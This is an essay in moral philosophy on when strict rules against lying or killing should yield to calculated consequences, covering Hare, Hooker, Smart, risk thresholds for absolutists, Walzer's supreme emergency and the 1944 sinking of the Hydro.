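R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives the best-known account of how a utilitarian can live by rules. Hare distinguished an intuitive level of thinking, at which people apply principles such as "do not lie", from a critical level, at which they choose those principles. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, describe the two imaginary figures Hare used to explain the distinction. An archangel with unlimited powers of reasoning would use only the critical level. A "prole" incapable of critical thought would rely entirely on intuition. Real people fall between the two, and Hare thought the right mixture was a question for psychology.

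On Hare's theory, the right act is the one the archangel would choose. On an ordinary day, people think about the principles and feel bad about breaking them, rather than trying to imitate the archangel. They turn to critical thinking when two principles conflict, or when a case is unlike any the principles were chosen to handle. The principles are therefore presumptions in everyday life, open to revision in strange cases.

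Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, allowed the agent's thoughts to differ even more from the standard that judges the act. He starts with a hedonist who wants the happiest possible life and notices that the happiest people rarely calculate their own happiness. Many of them are loyal to their friends, so the hedonist sets out to become a loyal friend, which means caring about friends for their own sake. Railton compares this to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. After a coach tells him to concentrate on the play itself, the player comes to love it and plays better, without ever having to hide from himself that he wanted to win.

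A sophisticated consequentialist treats the general good in the same way. *The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, describes such a person as committed to living in whatever way is best by consequentialist standards, without caring much about reasoning in consequentialist terms. For Railton, an act is right if it contributes most to a weighted sum of goods such as happiness, knowledge and autonomy. The agent may think only of a friend or a promise, provided they would not act as they do if it were incompatible with the kind of life the standard recommends. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition. A person who discovers that their honesty is doing harm overall would therefore try to change their character, which takes longer than deciding to lie.

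This could support a prohibition. If people who never consider lying do more good than people who weigh each lie, the sophisticated consequentialist has reason to become someone who never considers it. The weak point is the counterfactual condition. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argued that this condition spoils friendship even when the agent never thinks about it, because friendship is partly defined by the conditions under which a person would end it. Honesty raises a similar worry. An official who has been honest for decades because honesty does good could read a frightening report about a coming disaster and conclude that honesty no longer does.

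### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Hare, Railton and Chappell use rules to decide what to do, but judge the act itself by its consequences. Hooker makes rules part of the standard for judging acts. On his theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would produce the greatest expected value. People have internalised a rule when it shapes their motives and dispositions. Teaching rules this thoroughly takes effort, especially if they are numerous, complicated or contrary to natural inclination, so the best code is fairly short. It forbids assault, theft, lying and breaking promises, and requires people to take special care of their children and friends and, within limits, to help others.

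The agent thinks about these rules, not about expected value. When rules conflict, one can outweigh another, and a rule to prevent disasters overrides the rest. Hooker limits how much self-sacrifice this rule can require. The rule allows an agent to break a promise or tell a lie if that is the only way to prevent a disaster, but not to tell an ordinary lie that would make things slightly better.

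Hooker puts rules into the standard partly because act consequentialism has an awkward result about blame. Suppose a person follows the procedure that act consequentialism recommends, and it leads to an act that is wrong under the theory. Act consequentialists usually say that others should blame this person if doing so would do good. They would have to say the same about someone who followed the procedure and did the right act. Hooker admits that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive.

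The two theories also differ over whether everyone gets the same rules. Under act consequentialism, each person should use whatever procedure would work best for them, so an official with unusually good judgement might be entitled to a looser rule against lying than a colleague. Rule consequentialism applies one code to everybody, which removes an exemption that people with bad judgement would also claim.

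Whether the disaster rule permits the official to lie depends on how likely the lie must be to work. A lie that reduces the chance of a billion deaths by two in a million will almost certainly prevent nothing. If the official has to multiply this small probability by the number of lives to apply the exception, the official is back to deciding by calculation. Hooker's test gives a reason to choose a stricter exception. If the accepted code let officials lie whenever a lie had a tiny chance of averting disaster, people who knew the code would have little reason to believe official warnings. So the theory supports a strong presumption against lying, which gives way when a disaster is likely and lying would probably prevent it.

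### When a biased rule beats an unbiased calculation

Statistics provides another argument for rules. An estimate's bias is the difference between its average and the true value, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Together they determine the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distance from the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a careful calculation has no bias and a variance of 25.

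- Rule: 3² + 1 = 10
- Calculation: 0² + 25 = 25

The rule is more accurate than the calculation by this measure, even though only the calculation is right on average. In the blog post *Moral rules* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Baron compares following a moral rule to choosing a simple statistical method to avoid fitting a model to noise. Neither requires self-deception. A person who follows the rule for this reason expects it to have better consequences, despite first appearances.

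The result depends on the numbers. The calculation is more accurate than the rule once its variance falls below 10, and averaging three independent calculations would achieve this by cutting the variance from 25 to about 8.3.

A more serious limitation is that the official needs only the right choice, not an accurate figure. Suppose the rule is biased towards caution, so that it undervalues the act by 3 on average, that the errors are normally distributed, and that the official goes ahead whenever the estimate is above zero.

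| True value of the act | Chance that the rule leads to the right choice | Chance that the calculation does |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 16% | 66% |
| −2 | over 99.9% | 66% |

The rule prevents nearly all of the harmful acts but also most of the good ones. If every act is worth either +2 or −2, the rule leads to more right choices only when fewer than about 41 per cent of the acts are good. Noise in the calculation therefore justifies a rule against deception only if there is also evidence that most of the deceptions people consider would do harm.

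Extreme stakes increase both kinds of error. A tiny mistake about a probability can reverse the result of a calculation, but following a rule despite a large, well-supported benefit from breaking it can lead to millions of deaths. An agent who wants to avoid both mistakes should treat the rule as a presumption, still doing the calculation but acting against the rule only when the result is large compared with its likely error.

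### What psychologists have disagreed about

In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued that people can rely on cost-benefit analysis only in the very narrow domain where they can anticipate consequences unambiguously. Elsewhere, they argued, following a moral rule may lead to better consequences. They were questioning the view, common among psychologists, that adherence to moral rules is a source of bias and that cost-benefit analysis is the better method.

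Bennis, Medin and Bartels objected partly to how experiments are set up. A researcher might ask whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge to save several other people, and expect participants to accept that the push will work and that nothing else matters. Participants may reasonably bring in what they know about the world, where such plans often fail. Rules may also contain information that a calculation lacks. Their paper *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes* describes natural selection, cultural evolution and personal experience as ways of learning from costs and benefits that the person calculating often cannot see.

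Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene replied in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010) that these were good suggestions for improving cost-benefit analysis, but not reasons to eliminate it. They described an experiment about a company with an unprofitable cancer drug that sold for $3 a pill. People who were shown only one option judged the company more harshly for raising the price to $9 than for selling the drug to a firm that would charge $15. People who compared the two options judged the sale more harshly. Bazerman and Greene concluded that people who consider options one at a time rely too much on moral rules.

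Baron raised a different problem in *Moral rules*. If people follow rules because rules lead to better outcomes, they should believe that their choices have the best consequences. But in many studies, participants prefer an option that they admit does not have the best consequences. Barry Schwartz was more sympathetic to Bennis and his co-authors, arguing in *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010) that the limits they had identified apply to decision making in general, and that in realistic conditions cost-benefit analysis "often substitutes counting for thinking".

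Bazerman and Greene objected that nobody had shown that rules generally lead to better outcomes than careful analysis. Bennis and colleagues replied that nobody had shown the reverse either. They argued that neither method is sufficient and that researchers should study which works in which setting. They also cited a handful of cases in which rules seemed to have done better, but these cannot settle the general question.

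The consequences of actions in an unprecedented disaster are far from clear, so their argument suggests that calculation will do badly there. But rules may not do well either. People learned the rule against lying from ordinary life, and no society has experience of which lies prevent extinction. Experience does show the harms of lying, such as lost trust and ignored warnings. It therefore supports a presumption against lying to prevent extinction, but the benefit of such a lie remains almost as uncertain as before.

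### Rule worship

The most famous objection to following rules comes from Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. Suppose a rule leads to the best results in 99 per cent of cases. Smart agreed it would be an excellent guide for anyone who lacked the time or impartiality to assess the consequences. But suppose someone has worked out the consequences, has perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule this time will have better results. Smart thought it "monstrous" to say that this person should still obey the rule. He called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery.

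Smart illustrated the point with John Stuart Mill's comparison of moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of tables that saves sailors from calculating their position from astronomical data. He imagined an almanac that was right only 99 per cent of the time, and a long calculation that was always right. It would be absurd for a sailor to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the almanac, and follow the almanac anyway.

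But he added that the sailor might be right to follow the almanac if errors in the calculation were likely enough. Suppose the calculation is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the almanac's. When only one of the two is right, it is the almanac about 84 per cent of the time. So a sailor can generally trust the calculation and still be wise to follow the almanac when they disagree.

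The charge of rule worship therefore counts against a prohibition, which would bind the official even when the answer was clear, but not against a presumption, since the official does not know that the lie will do more good. In another of Smart's examples, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thought the man should give the money to the hospital, although he was pretty sure that he himself would keep the promise out of habit.

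Hooker replies that, because of the disaster rule, rule consequentialism does not require people to keep a promise when doing so would allow a disaster. He also replies that the theory would be incoherent only if it began with an overriding commitment to bring about the best consequences, and it need not. He defends the theory on the grounds that it fits people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, and explains them with a single impartial principle.

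This answers the charge of incoherence but will not persuade someone who does begin with that commitment. Chappell calls rule utilitarianism "not really consequentialist", and Baron asks in *Moral rules* why anyone should follow rules that harm people more than necessary. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept a prohibition on lying if people who never consider lying bring about better outcomes than people who consider it and sometimes get it wrong. That is a factual claim, and it might be true of only some people.

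### The collapse objection

Another objection is that rule consequentialism ends up recommending the same acts as act consequentialism. If a rule sometimes prevents people from doing the best act, it would seem better for everyone to follow a revised rule that adds "unless breaking it would have better consequences". If the same is true of every rule, the ideal code tells people to do whatever is best.

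Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, gives two reasons why the collapse argument fails. The first concerns coordination. Suppose two villages can each open a floodgate. If both do, ten people survive; if neither does, six survive; and if only one does, nobody survives. When neither village opens its gate, each is doing the best it can given what the other is doing, so both satisfy act consequentialism. A rule requiring both to open their gates would save four more people. The second reason is that the argument assumes everyone follows the ideal code. When some people do not, following it is not always best.

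Hooker's emphasis on internalisation provides a further defence of rules. A code full of exceptions is hard to teach, and Hare had noticed how quickly exceptions accumulate, writing out a principle that had already reached 43 words. People also cannot rely on each other's promises if everyone keeps them only when doing so seems best. This defence works because people learn slowly and calculate badly. For flawless reasoners who trusted one another's calculations, the best code might well be to do whatever is best.

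In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl uses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson to show what a separate theory of rules can achieve. A lynch mob will hang five people unless the sheriff frames one person for murder. Doing so would not by itself destroy public trust in the courts, so an act consequentialist who is sure of getting away with it has trouble explaining why it would be wrong. But a trusted justice system exists only because officials generally refuse to do such things, and a rule consequentialist can count the value of that practice against framing the person.

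This argument supports a stronger rule than any argument about error does, because it applies even if the sheriff's calculation is correct. But the disaster rule makes the result less certain. Hooker counts a single death as a disaster that can justify breaking a minor promise. Anyone writing a code that includes his rule would need to decide how many deaths, if any, could justify framing an innocent person.

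Judging rules by how they would work if others followed them also has a drawback. If everybody accepted a rule never to use violence, the world would be peaceful, but in the actual world that rule would leave people unable to defend the weak. Some rule consequentialists therefore ask what would happen if only most people accepted a rule, and Hooker suggests 90 per cent. Podgorski thinks this misses the real problem. He imagines a device that produces endless good things only if everyone does a jumping jack at noon every day, and another that destroys the universe if anyone does one while others do not. A rule to do jumping jacks would have the best results if everyone followed it, but following it in the actual world would be catastrophic. If the devices are set to respond at 90 per cent, Hooker's version faces the same problem.

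The devices are silly, but an official could face a similar problem. A code of honesty that works well when nine governments in ten follow it may work badly for a government that follows it alone. Perl accepts some of these objections. He argues that others, which target theories that judge the patterns people actually follow, beg the question because they assume we can tell how moral truths would change if the facts were different.

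### When high stakes reopen the question

Hare's theory calls for critical thinking in unusual cases, such as a threat to a billion lives. A follower of Hare would therefore live by principles when little was at stake and calculate consequences when such calculations were most fragile.

Agrawal and Danks developed Hare's idea with tools from cognitive science. They assume, without endorsing it, that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and ask how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide. They conclude that the agent should follow maxims, such as "do no harm", and think about overriding one only when the thinking is worth the time and effort.

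Suppose that following the maxim is worth 0, and that overriding it is equally likely to gain 2N or lose 2N. The agent can find out which by spending some time on analysis. If the answer is a gain, the agent overrides the maxim; if it is a loss, the agent follows the maxim and gets 0. The analysis is therefore worth

½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N

When N is small, analysis takes more effort than it is worth, so the agent should follow the maxim without thinking, and stop to think only when N is large enough. The authors compare this to chess, where players try to control the centre of the board but abandon the principle when they see a forced checkmate. They regard this flexibility as an answer to both rule worship and collapse, because agents use simple maxims in most cases but set them aside when the stakes justify the effort.

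In this model, a maxim is a rule of thumb and analysis ends in certainty. A chess player can check every move of a forced checkmate, but the official cannot check whether a lie will prevent a disaster. Suppose instead that overriding the maxim is right in only one case in 100, and that the analysis gives the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. Because good cases are so rare, the analysis will favour overriding wrongly 11 times for every time it does so correctly. The agent should therefore follow the maxim whatever the result of the analysis, which makes the analysis useless even if it takes no time or effort. Raising N does not help, because it raises the gains and losses equally.

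This defence of a strong presumption works well when mistakes are about as harmful as successes are beneficial, but it fails when the possible gain is more than 11 times the possible loss. The ratio is far higher for an official who hopes to save a billion lives with a lie.

Agrawal and Danks also explain why some rules feel absolute. In Russian roulette, a player has a five-in-six chance of a small thrill and a one-in-six chance of death. Someone who imagined ten random plays would have a 16 per cent chance of never imagining a death, in which case they would play. People need about 51 imagined plays to be 99.99 per cent sure of refusing. If they imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, they can reach the right answer sooner. Agrawal and Danks say they would then need only one imagined play, but the weighting formula they borrow makes the thrill and the death equally likely to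 come to mind, so the player would need about 14.

The habit of imagining the worst outcome makes people refuse Russian roulette, but it could also mislead the official. It makes a remote disaster seem more urgent, which makes the lie that might prevent the disaster seem more urgent too.

A follower of Hare can reply that critical thinking does not have to take place during the emergency. Governments can decide in calm conditions what would count as an emergency, how strong the evidence must be and who has to agree before anyone may deceive the public. An official who later faces a case only has to check whether it meets the conditions. But nobody can foresee every case, so whoever writes the rule must also decide whether the ban on deception holds in unforeseen ones. If it lapses, the official has to calculate during the emergency after all. If it holds, it rules out deception in all such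 cases, including some where a lie would have saved a great many people.

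## Strict rules under risk and in emergencies

A presumption against killing or lying still requires an agent to weigh evidence. A prohibition also requires judgments about probability. The agent never has to estimate what an act would achieve, but often cannot tell whether it would break the prohibition. Driving to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and going to a football match might break a promise the fan has forgotten. Anyone who follows a rule against killing therefore needs to know how much risk of killing it permits.

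The problem arises mainly for deontology, the family of moral theories that include constraints. An absolutist is a deontologist who thinks that some constraint has no exceptions, however bad the consequences of keeping it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three policies that an absolutist could adopt towards an act that may or may not break the constraint:

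- Forbid the act if there is any chance at all that it breaks the constraint. Since nearly every act has some chance of killing someone, this forbids nearly everything.
- Forbid the act only if it is certain to break the constraint. Almost nothing is certain, so the constraint almost never applies.
- Set a limit, such as 10 per cent, and forbid the act whatever its benefits if the risk is higher.

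Only the limit leaves room for both driving and a working rule against killing.

### Two Skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against limits with a case in which two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident, and the marksman cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

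Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either skier alone, since 8 per cent is below the limit. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4 per cent, which exceeds the limit, so the marksman may not shoot both.

The absolutist could judge each shot separately and ignore the total. Jackson and Smith then suppose that the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a 15.4 per cent risk, so the theory forbids it but permits the same two killings with two bullets.

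Adding up all the risks does not work either. Huemer applies this idea to criminal courts, which everyone knows will sometimes punish an innocent person. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10 per cent limit. After 1,054 such convictions, the chance that at least one prisoner is innocent passes 10 per cent, and the courts would have to close. If jurors counted only their own risks, someone who had served before might need stronger evidence to convict than a newcomer on the same jury.

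Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, replied that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately, because the constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts can also stay open, because no defendant faces a large risk of wrongful punishment.

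But the original problem returns if one person faces two independent 8 per cent risks. Huemer also describes a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are non-combatants. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. Under a 10 per cent limit for each person, Joe may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of living in the chosen one. A further limit on the expected number of victims would forbid this, but it would also mean adding the two skiers' risks together again.

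Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, lists four things people want from an absolutist theory: it should give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that only risk breaking a constraint, permit others that carry such a risk, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. He proves that no theory can do all four if it judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. Such a theory needs a fixed limit on risk, and enough small permissible risks will together exceed it. His proof doesn't rule out theories that compare an act with its alternatives.

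### Where to put the limit

A limit of 10 per cent is also arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a less arbitrary limit from stochastic dominance, the principle of preferring one option to another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. For an absolutist about promises, breaking a promise is the worst outcome and keeping one is the best. If the man made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised.

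| Outcome at least as good as | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting with no promise (5) | 100% | 50% |
| The game with no promise (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting does at least as well on every row, so he should paint. If the chance of a promise is 49 per cent, the game is more likely to reach 20, and neither option dominates. The limit on the chance of a promise is therefore one half in simple cases like this one, but 40 per cent in a version where his team might lose and spoil the afternoon.

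That is far too lax for graver constraints. A judge should not imprison someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that deontologists may want stricter principles, and offers dominance as a minimum. But if the limit depends on how serious the wrong is, the theory moves towards multiplying the seriousness of each wrong by its probability, which he thinks gives up much of what is distinctive about deontology.

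Tarsney also argues against absolutism in small steps. Suppose that someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so in separate incidents, and so may one person, a thousand times. That person may also take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, or if the person knows the names of those ten. The person may therefore kill ten named innocent people to save 10,000.

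An absolutist has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from pressing a button that carries out a thousand separate choices to pressing the same button when it is the only choice available. But rejecting that step means that whether someone may press the button depends on whether there are other buttons nearby, which is hard to believe.

### Ranking constraints above everything else

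Another way to represent an absolute constraint is to give a violation infinite negative value. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith shows why this fails. In his example, a patient will die without treatment, and any of three drugs would cure the disease. The first has a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient, the second a 1 per cent chance and the third a one-in-100-million chance. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if killing the patient has infinite negative value, any positive chance of doing so makes a drug's expected value infinitely negative, so all three drugs rank equally.

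The absolutist can repair this by ranking options first by their chance of breaking the constraint, and using other benefits only to break ties. The doctor then picks the safest drug. But this ranking requires giving up any benefit, however large and certain, for even the slightest reduction in the risk of a violation. If driving food to a starving city has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian and staying at home has none, the driver must stay at home. This is very close to fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good, except that the tiny chance here is of avoiding a wrong. Someone who rejects expected value because it is fanatical has no reason to prefer this ranking.

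Absolutists could ignore sufficiently small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that this rescues absolutism but seriously undermines rational choice. Martin Smith suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable. An agent would then have to judge what counts as abnormal, which is hard in an unprecedented disaster because nearly everything is abnormal.

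The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty describes a more promising method, which caps the value of saving lives. Suppose that saving any number of lives has a value of at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then an act that is certain to kill an innocent person is wrong, even if it saves a billion others. But a risk p of killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000p, so a risk below 10 per cent can be permissible if the benefit is close enough to the cap.

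Whether this helps the marksman depends on how quickly the value of saving lives approaches the ceiling. If saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 2), saving ten is worth 83.3 and saving twenty is worth 90.9. One shot has an expected cost of 80, for a net gain of 3.3, while two shots have an expected cost of 160, for a net loss of 69.1. The marksman should therefore shoot one skier and let the other avalanche kill ten people, even though the two groups are exactly alike. Martin Smith objects more generally that this method places different values on the wellbeing of different people.

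Huemer's own proposal avoids that result. He gives the constraint a large but finite weight and multiplies that weight by the probability of a violation. If it takes saving 1,000 lives to justify one certain killing, it takes saving 80 to justify an 8 per cent risk of killing, and 160 to justify two such risks. So the marksman should shoot neither skier, whether the shots are judged separately or together. The table compares the proposals, including what they imply about a killing that has only a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people.

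| How the agent treats killing | May shoot one skier? | May shoot both? | May kill one person to save a billion for certain? | May kill one person for a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10% on total risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ranked above everything else | No | No | No | No |
| Costs 1,000; lives worth at most 100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outweighed by 1,000 lives | No | No | Yes | Yes |

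The answer in the bottom right corner is fragile, since the killing becomes wrong if the chance is 0.5 in a million instead of two in a million. With a ceiling of 100, the same change makes no difference, because a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people is worth at most 0.0002, which could justify at most a one-in-five-million risk of killing someone. A ceiling therefore stops tiny chances of enormous benefits from deciding what the agent should do, but it also forbids killing to save a billion people even when the rescue is certain. Huemer's weights treat risks consistently and allow that rescue, but the answer still depends on small differences between tiny probabilities.

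Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks deontologists should not multiply wrongs by probabilities at all. In his example, a truck driver can save time by crossing farmland where children play, but would not be able to see them. It would be wrong to cross just to sell wheat sooner. But the driver should cross if the truck carries food for a famine and it is harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land. Multiplication can easily explain both verdicts, but Tenenbaum argues that deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and that a risk changes which act someone is performing. On this view, the driver can see that crossing a playground is reckless without calculating anything. The view is less helpful when people disagree about whether a new kind of act is reckless.

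### When keeping the rule means disaster

Absolutists face a difficulty besides uncertainty. Suppose that a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and an absolutist can accept the million deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the main alternative is threshold deontology. On this view, a constraint applies until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough, and beyond that point the consequences determine what is right. The threshold can be the same for every constraint, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it would take much worse consequences to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail.

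A threshold of 1,000 lives is hard to justify over one of 900. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander also noticed an odd result just below the threshold. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 1,000, but only 999 are in danger. An agent could put one more person in danger, and would then be free to kill the innocent person and save all 1,000. Michael Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes Alexander's complaint that thresholds are hopelessly ad hoc, added in desperation to save a theory from counterexamples. Cook, who defends moderate deontology, replies that thresholds based on common moral intuitions need not be arbitrary.

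An arbitrary threshold can still be stable. Speed limits are arbitrary within a range, but drivers can tell whether they are breaking them. A moral threshold is harder to follow because the agent has to estimate how many lives the act would save. If a threshold of 1,000 lives applies to expected lives saved, killing one person to prevent a billion deaths is permissible when it lowers the chance of disaster by at least one in a million. Without the constraint, one in a billion would be enough. The constraint makes the required reduction a thousand times larger, but still too small for anyone to measure.

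The threshold could instead be that the killing will probably save at least 1,000 people. Ordinary evidence can often show whether it will. This makes the verdict steadier, but it does so by ignoring most of what is at stake. An agent may kill for a 60 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people but not for a 40 per cent chance of saving a billion.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer defended an exception to the rule against attacking civilians, which he called "supreme emergency", a phrase of Winston Churchill's. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists its conditions: the state is a victim of aggression, it is about to lose the war, and defeat would be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of human rights. The attacks must also be necessary to prevent that defeat.

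Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought the bombing could be justified early in the war, when a Nazi victory was a real possibility and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. But as The Past's *War Classics* explains, he held that killing civilians could not be justified once Germany was in retreat and clearly going to lose. The Allies kept bombing, and most of the German civilians killed by it died in the later years of the war, which shows that an exception to a rule can do much of its harm after the reasons for it no longer apply.

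These conditions are easier to check than a one-in-a-million probability. A government usually knows whether an enemy has invaded and whether its own army is collapsing. Whether bombing cities will prevent defeat is much harder to know, and a desperate government has a strong motive to believe that it will. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. Most governments at war believe that they are the victims, so more of them are likely to use a public exception than its author intended.

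Critics have also accused Walzer of inconsistency, because he condemns terrorism and rejects utilitarianism but allows deliberate attacks on civilians when enough is at stake. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends this exception as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the importance Walzer gives to political community. Even if that defense answers the charge of inconsistency, governments would still have to observe the exception's limits in an emergency.

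The legal philosopher Alon Harel objects to writing such exceptions at all. In the extreme cases he considers, the only way to stop a disaster is to harm innocent people. Harel argues that both consequentialists and their traditional opponents are wrong to compare the value of human lives. He adds that even if harming the innocent is permissible in these cases, the agent should not be guided by a rule in deciding to do it.

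Adam Slavny finds both objections initially plausible but relatively weak on reflection. He defends the more moderate claim that how an agent deliberates matters morally. On his view, whether someone acts on certain conditions can affect whether the act is permissible and what others owe to those involved. This keeps part of Harel's point without abandoning rules.

One practical reason to share Harel's reluctance is that a written permission to kill innocent people could become a precedent, which officials might try to extend to new cases. But an official with no rule still has to decide, and will probably fall back on the calculation that rules were meant to replace. Leaving the case outside the rules makes sense only if judgement in an emergency is better than a rule written in advance, and fear and lack of time are reasons to doubt that.

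### The sinking of the *Hydro*

On 20 February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* on Lake Tinn. It was carrying heavy water from the Vemork plant bound for Germany, where physicists wanted it for a nuclear reactor. The Allies feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. The attack killed 18 people, 14 of them Norwegian civilians and crew, and 29 survived.

The saboteurs knew they would probably kill their own countrymen. The local team had asked London whether the operation was worth the likely reprisals, and London replied that destroying the heavy water was very important. They chose a Sunday sailing, when there would be fewer passengers, and timed the explosion for deep water so that the Germans could not recover the cargo. They could not warn the passengers without giving the plan away. When a watchman found them on board the night before, they told him they were hiding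 from the Gestapo.

An absolute rule against knowingly killing innocent people would have forbidden the sinking. A rule against killing them intentionally might have allowed it, because the plan would have worked just as well with no passengers. This distinction is the basis of the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a legitimate aim but not as a means to it. Walzer, who discusses an earlier commando raid on Vemork, adds that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. The choice of a Sunday partly met this requirement. The supreme emergency exception was meant for deliberate attacks on civilians, and it would not have applied anyway because Germany was already in retreat.

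The saboteurs still had to judge whether the benefit was large enough. Suppose that a German bomb would have killed 100,000 people. Counting only the 14 Norwegian deaths, the sinking would save more lives than it took, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of a bomb by more than about one in 7,000. Nobody in Norway or London could have estimated the chance that precisely. If each innocent death is justified only by saving 1,000 lives, the sinking had to lower the chance by 14 percentage points, and intelligence about the German programme could have helped the saboteurs judge whether it would. A strict threshold can therefore make a verdict less fragile when the stakes are large but limited. With a billion lives at stake, the same threshold would again require the agent to estimate a tiny probability, about 14 in a million.

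Later evidence suggests that the benefit was small. The German authorities had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, and the cargo held only about a tenth of the heavy water a working reactor needed, so the sinking probably fell well short of the 14 per cent requirement. But the saboteurs did not know this, and a policy of letting such cargoes through could have been disastrous if the programme had been further along. They were right at least to ask people with better information before acting.

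### Which rules to adopt

Someone who accepts the case for strict rules still needs to know which ones to follow. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks for a test to identify "deontological bars", hard rules that limit how people may try to improve the world. He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even one who is right should recognise that far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and that no leader would be safe if everyone with that belief acted on it.

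His question comes from a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies win the race to build superintelligence, and others want to campaign for a pause or ban. Each side suspects the other of crossing a line, either by supporting companies that might end the world or by building a mass movement that could attract dishonest or violent people.

Alexander first considers the familiar test of acting as if everyone would follow the same rule. This test forbids assassination. But since the world would be better if no country had an army, it would also require Ukraine to abolish its own, which would be disastrous if other countries kept theirs.

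Alexander next tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies, and still forbids assassination where it is rare. But it would also let him exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog, which he thinks he should not do, because there is no working norm against mild misinformation online. People eager to break a norm will also claim that it has already failed. He does not think that several attempts on President Trump's life would make retaliation acceptable, but he expects that somebody will think so.

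Alexander's best attempt at a test for choosing rules combines two ideas. People should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that keeping it means cooperating while an enemy does not. This test excuses Ukraine but not the misleading blogger, because other bloggers' exaggerations are not aimed at him and do not guarantee that he will lose. If the blogger loses 10 per cent of his subscribers to less honest rivals, Alexander thinks this is not enough to justify joining them, but cannot say what figure would be. The test therefore depends on an arbitrary threshold again.

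A harder case for the combined test is a person who could take a job as a concentration camp guard and be only 90 per cent as brutal as the other guards. The norm against such work has already failed there, so the test seems to allow the job. Alexander suggests that ruling it out requires people to act as if everyone would follow their rule, even when they know that others will not, but that brings back the problem of disarmament. He concludes that neither side in the AI dispute is currently breaking a bar, but admits that his reasoning about the companies would also excuse the guard.

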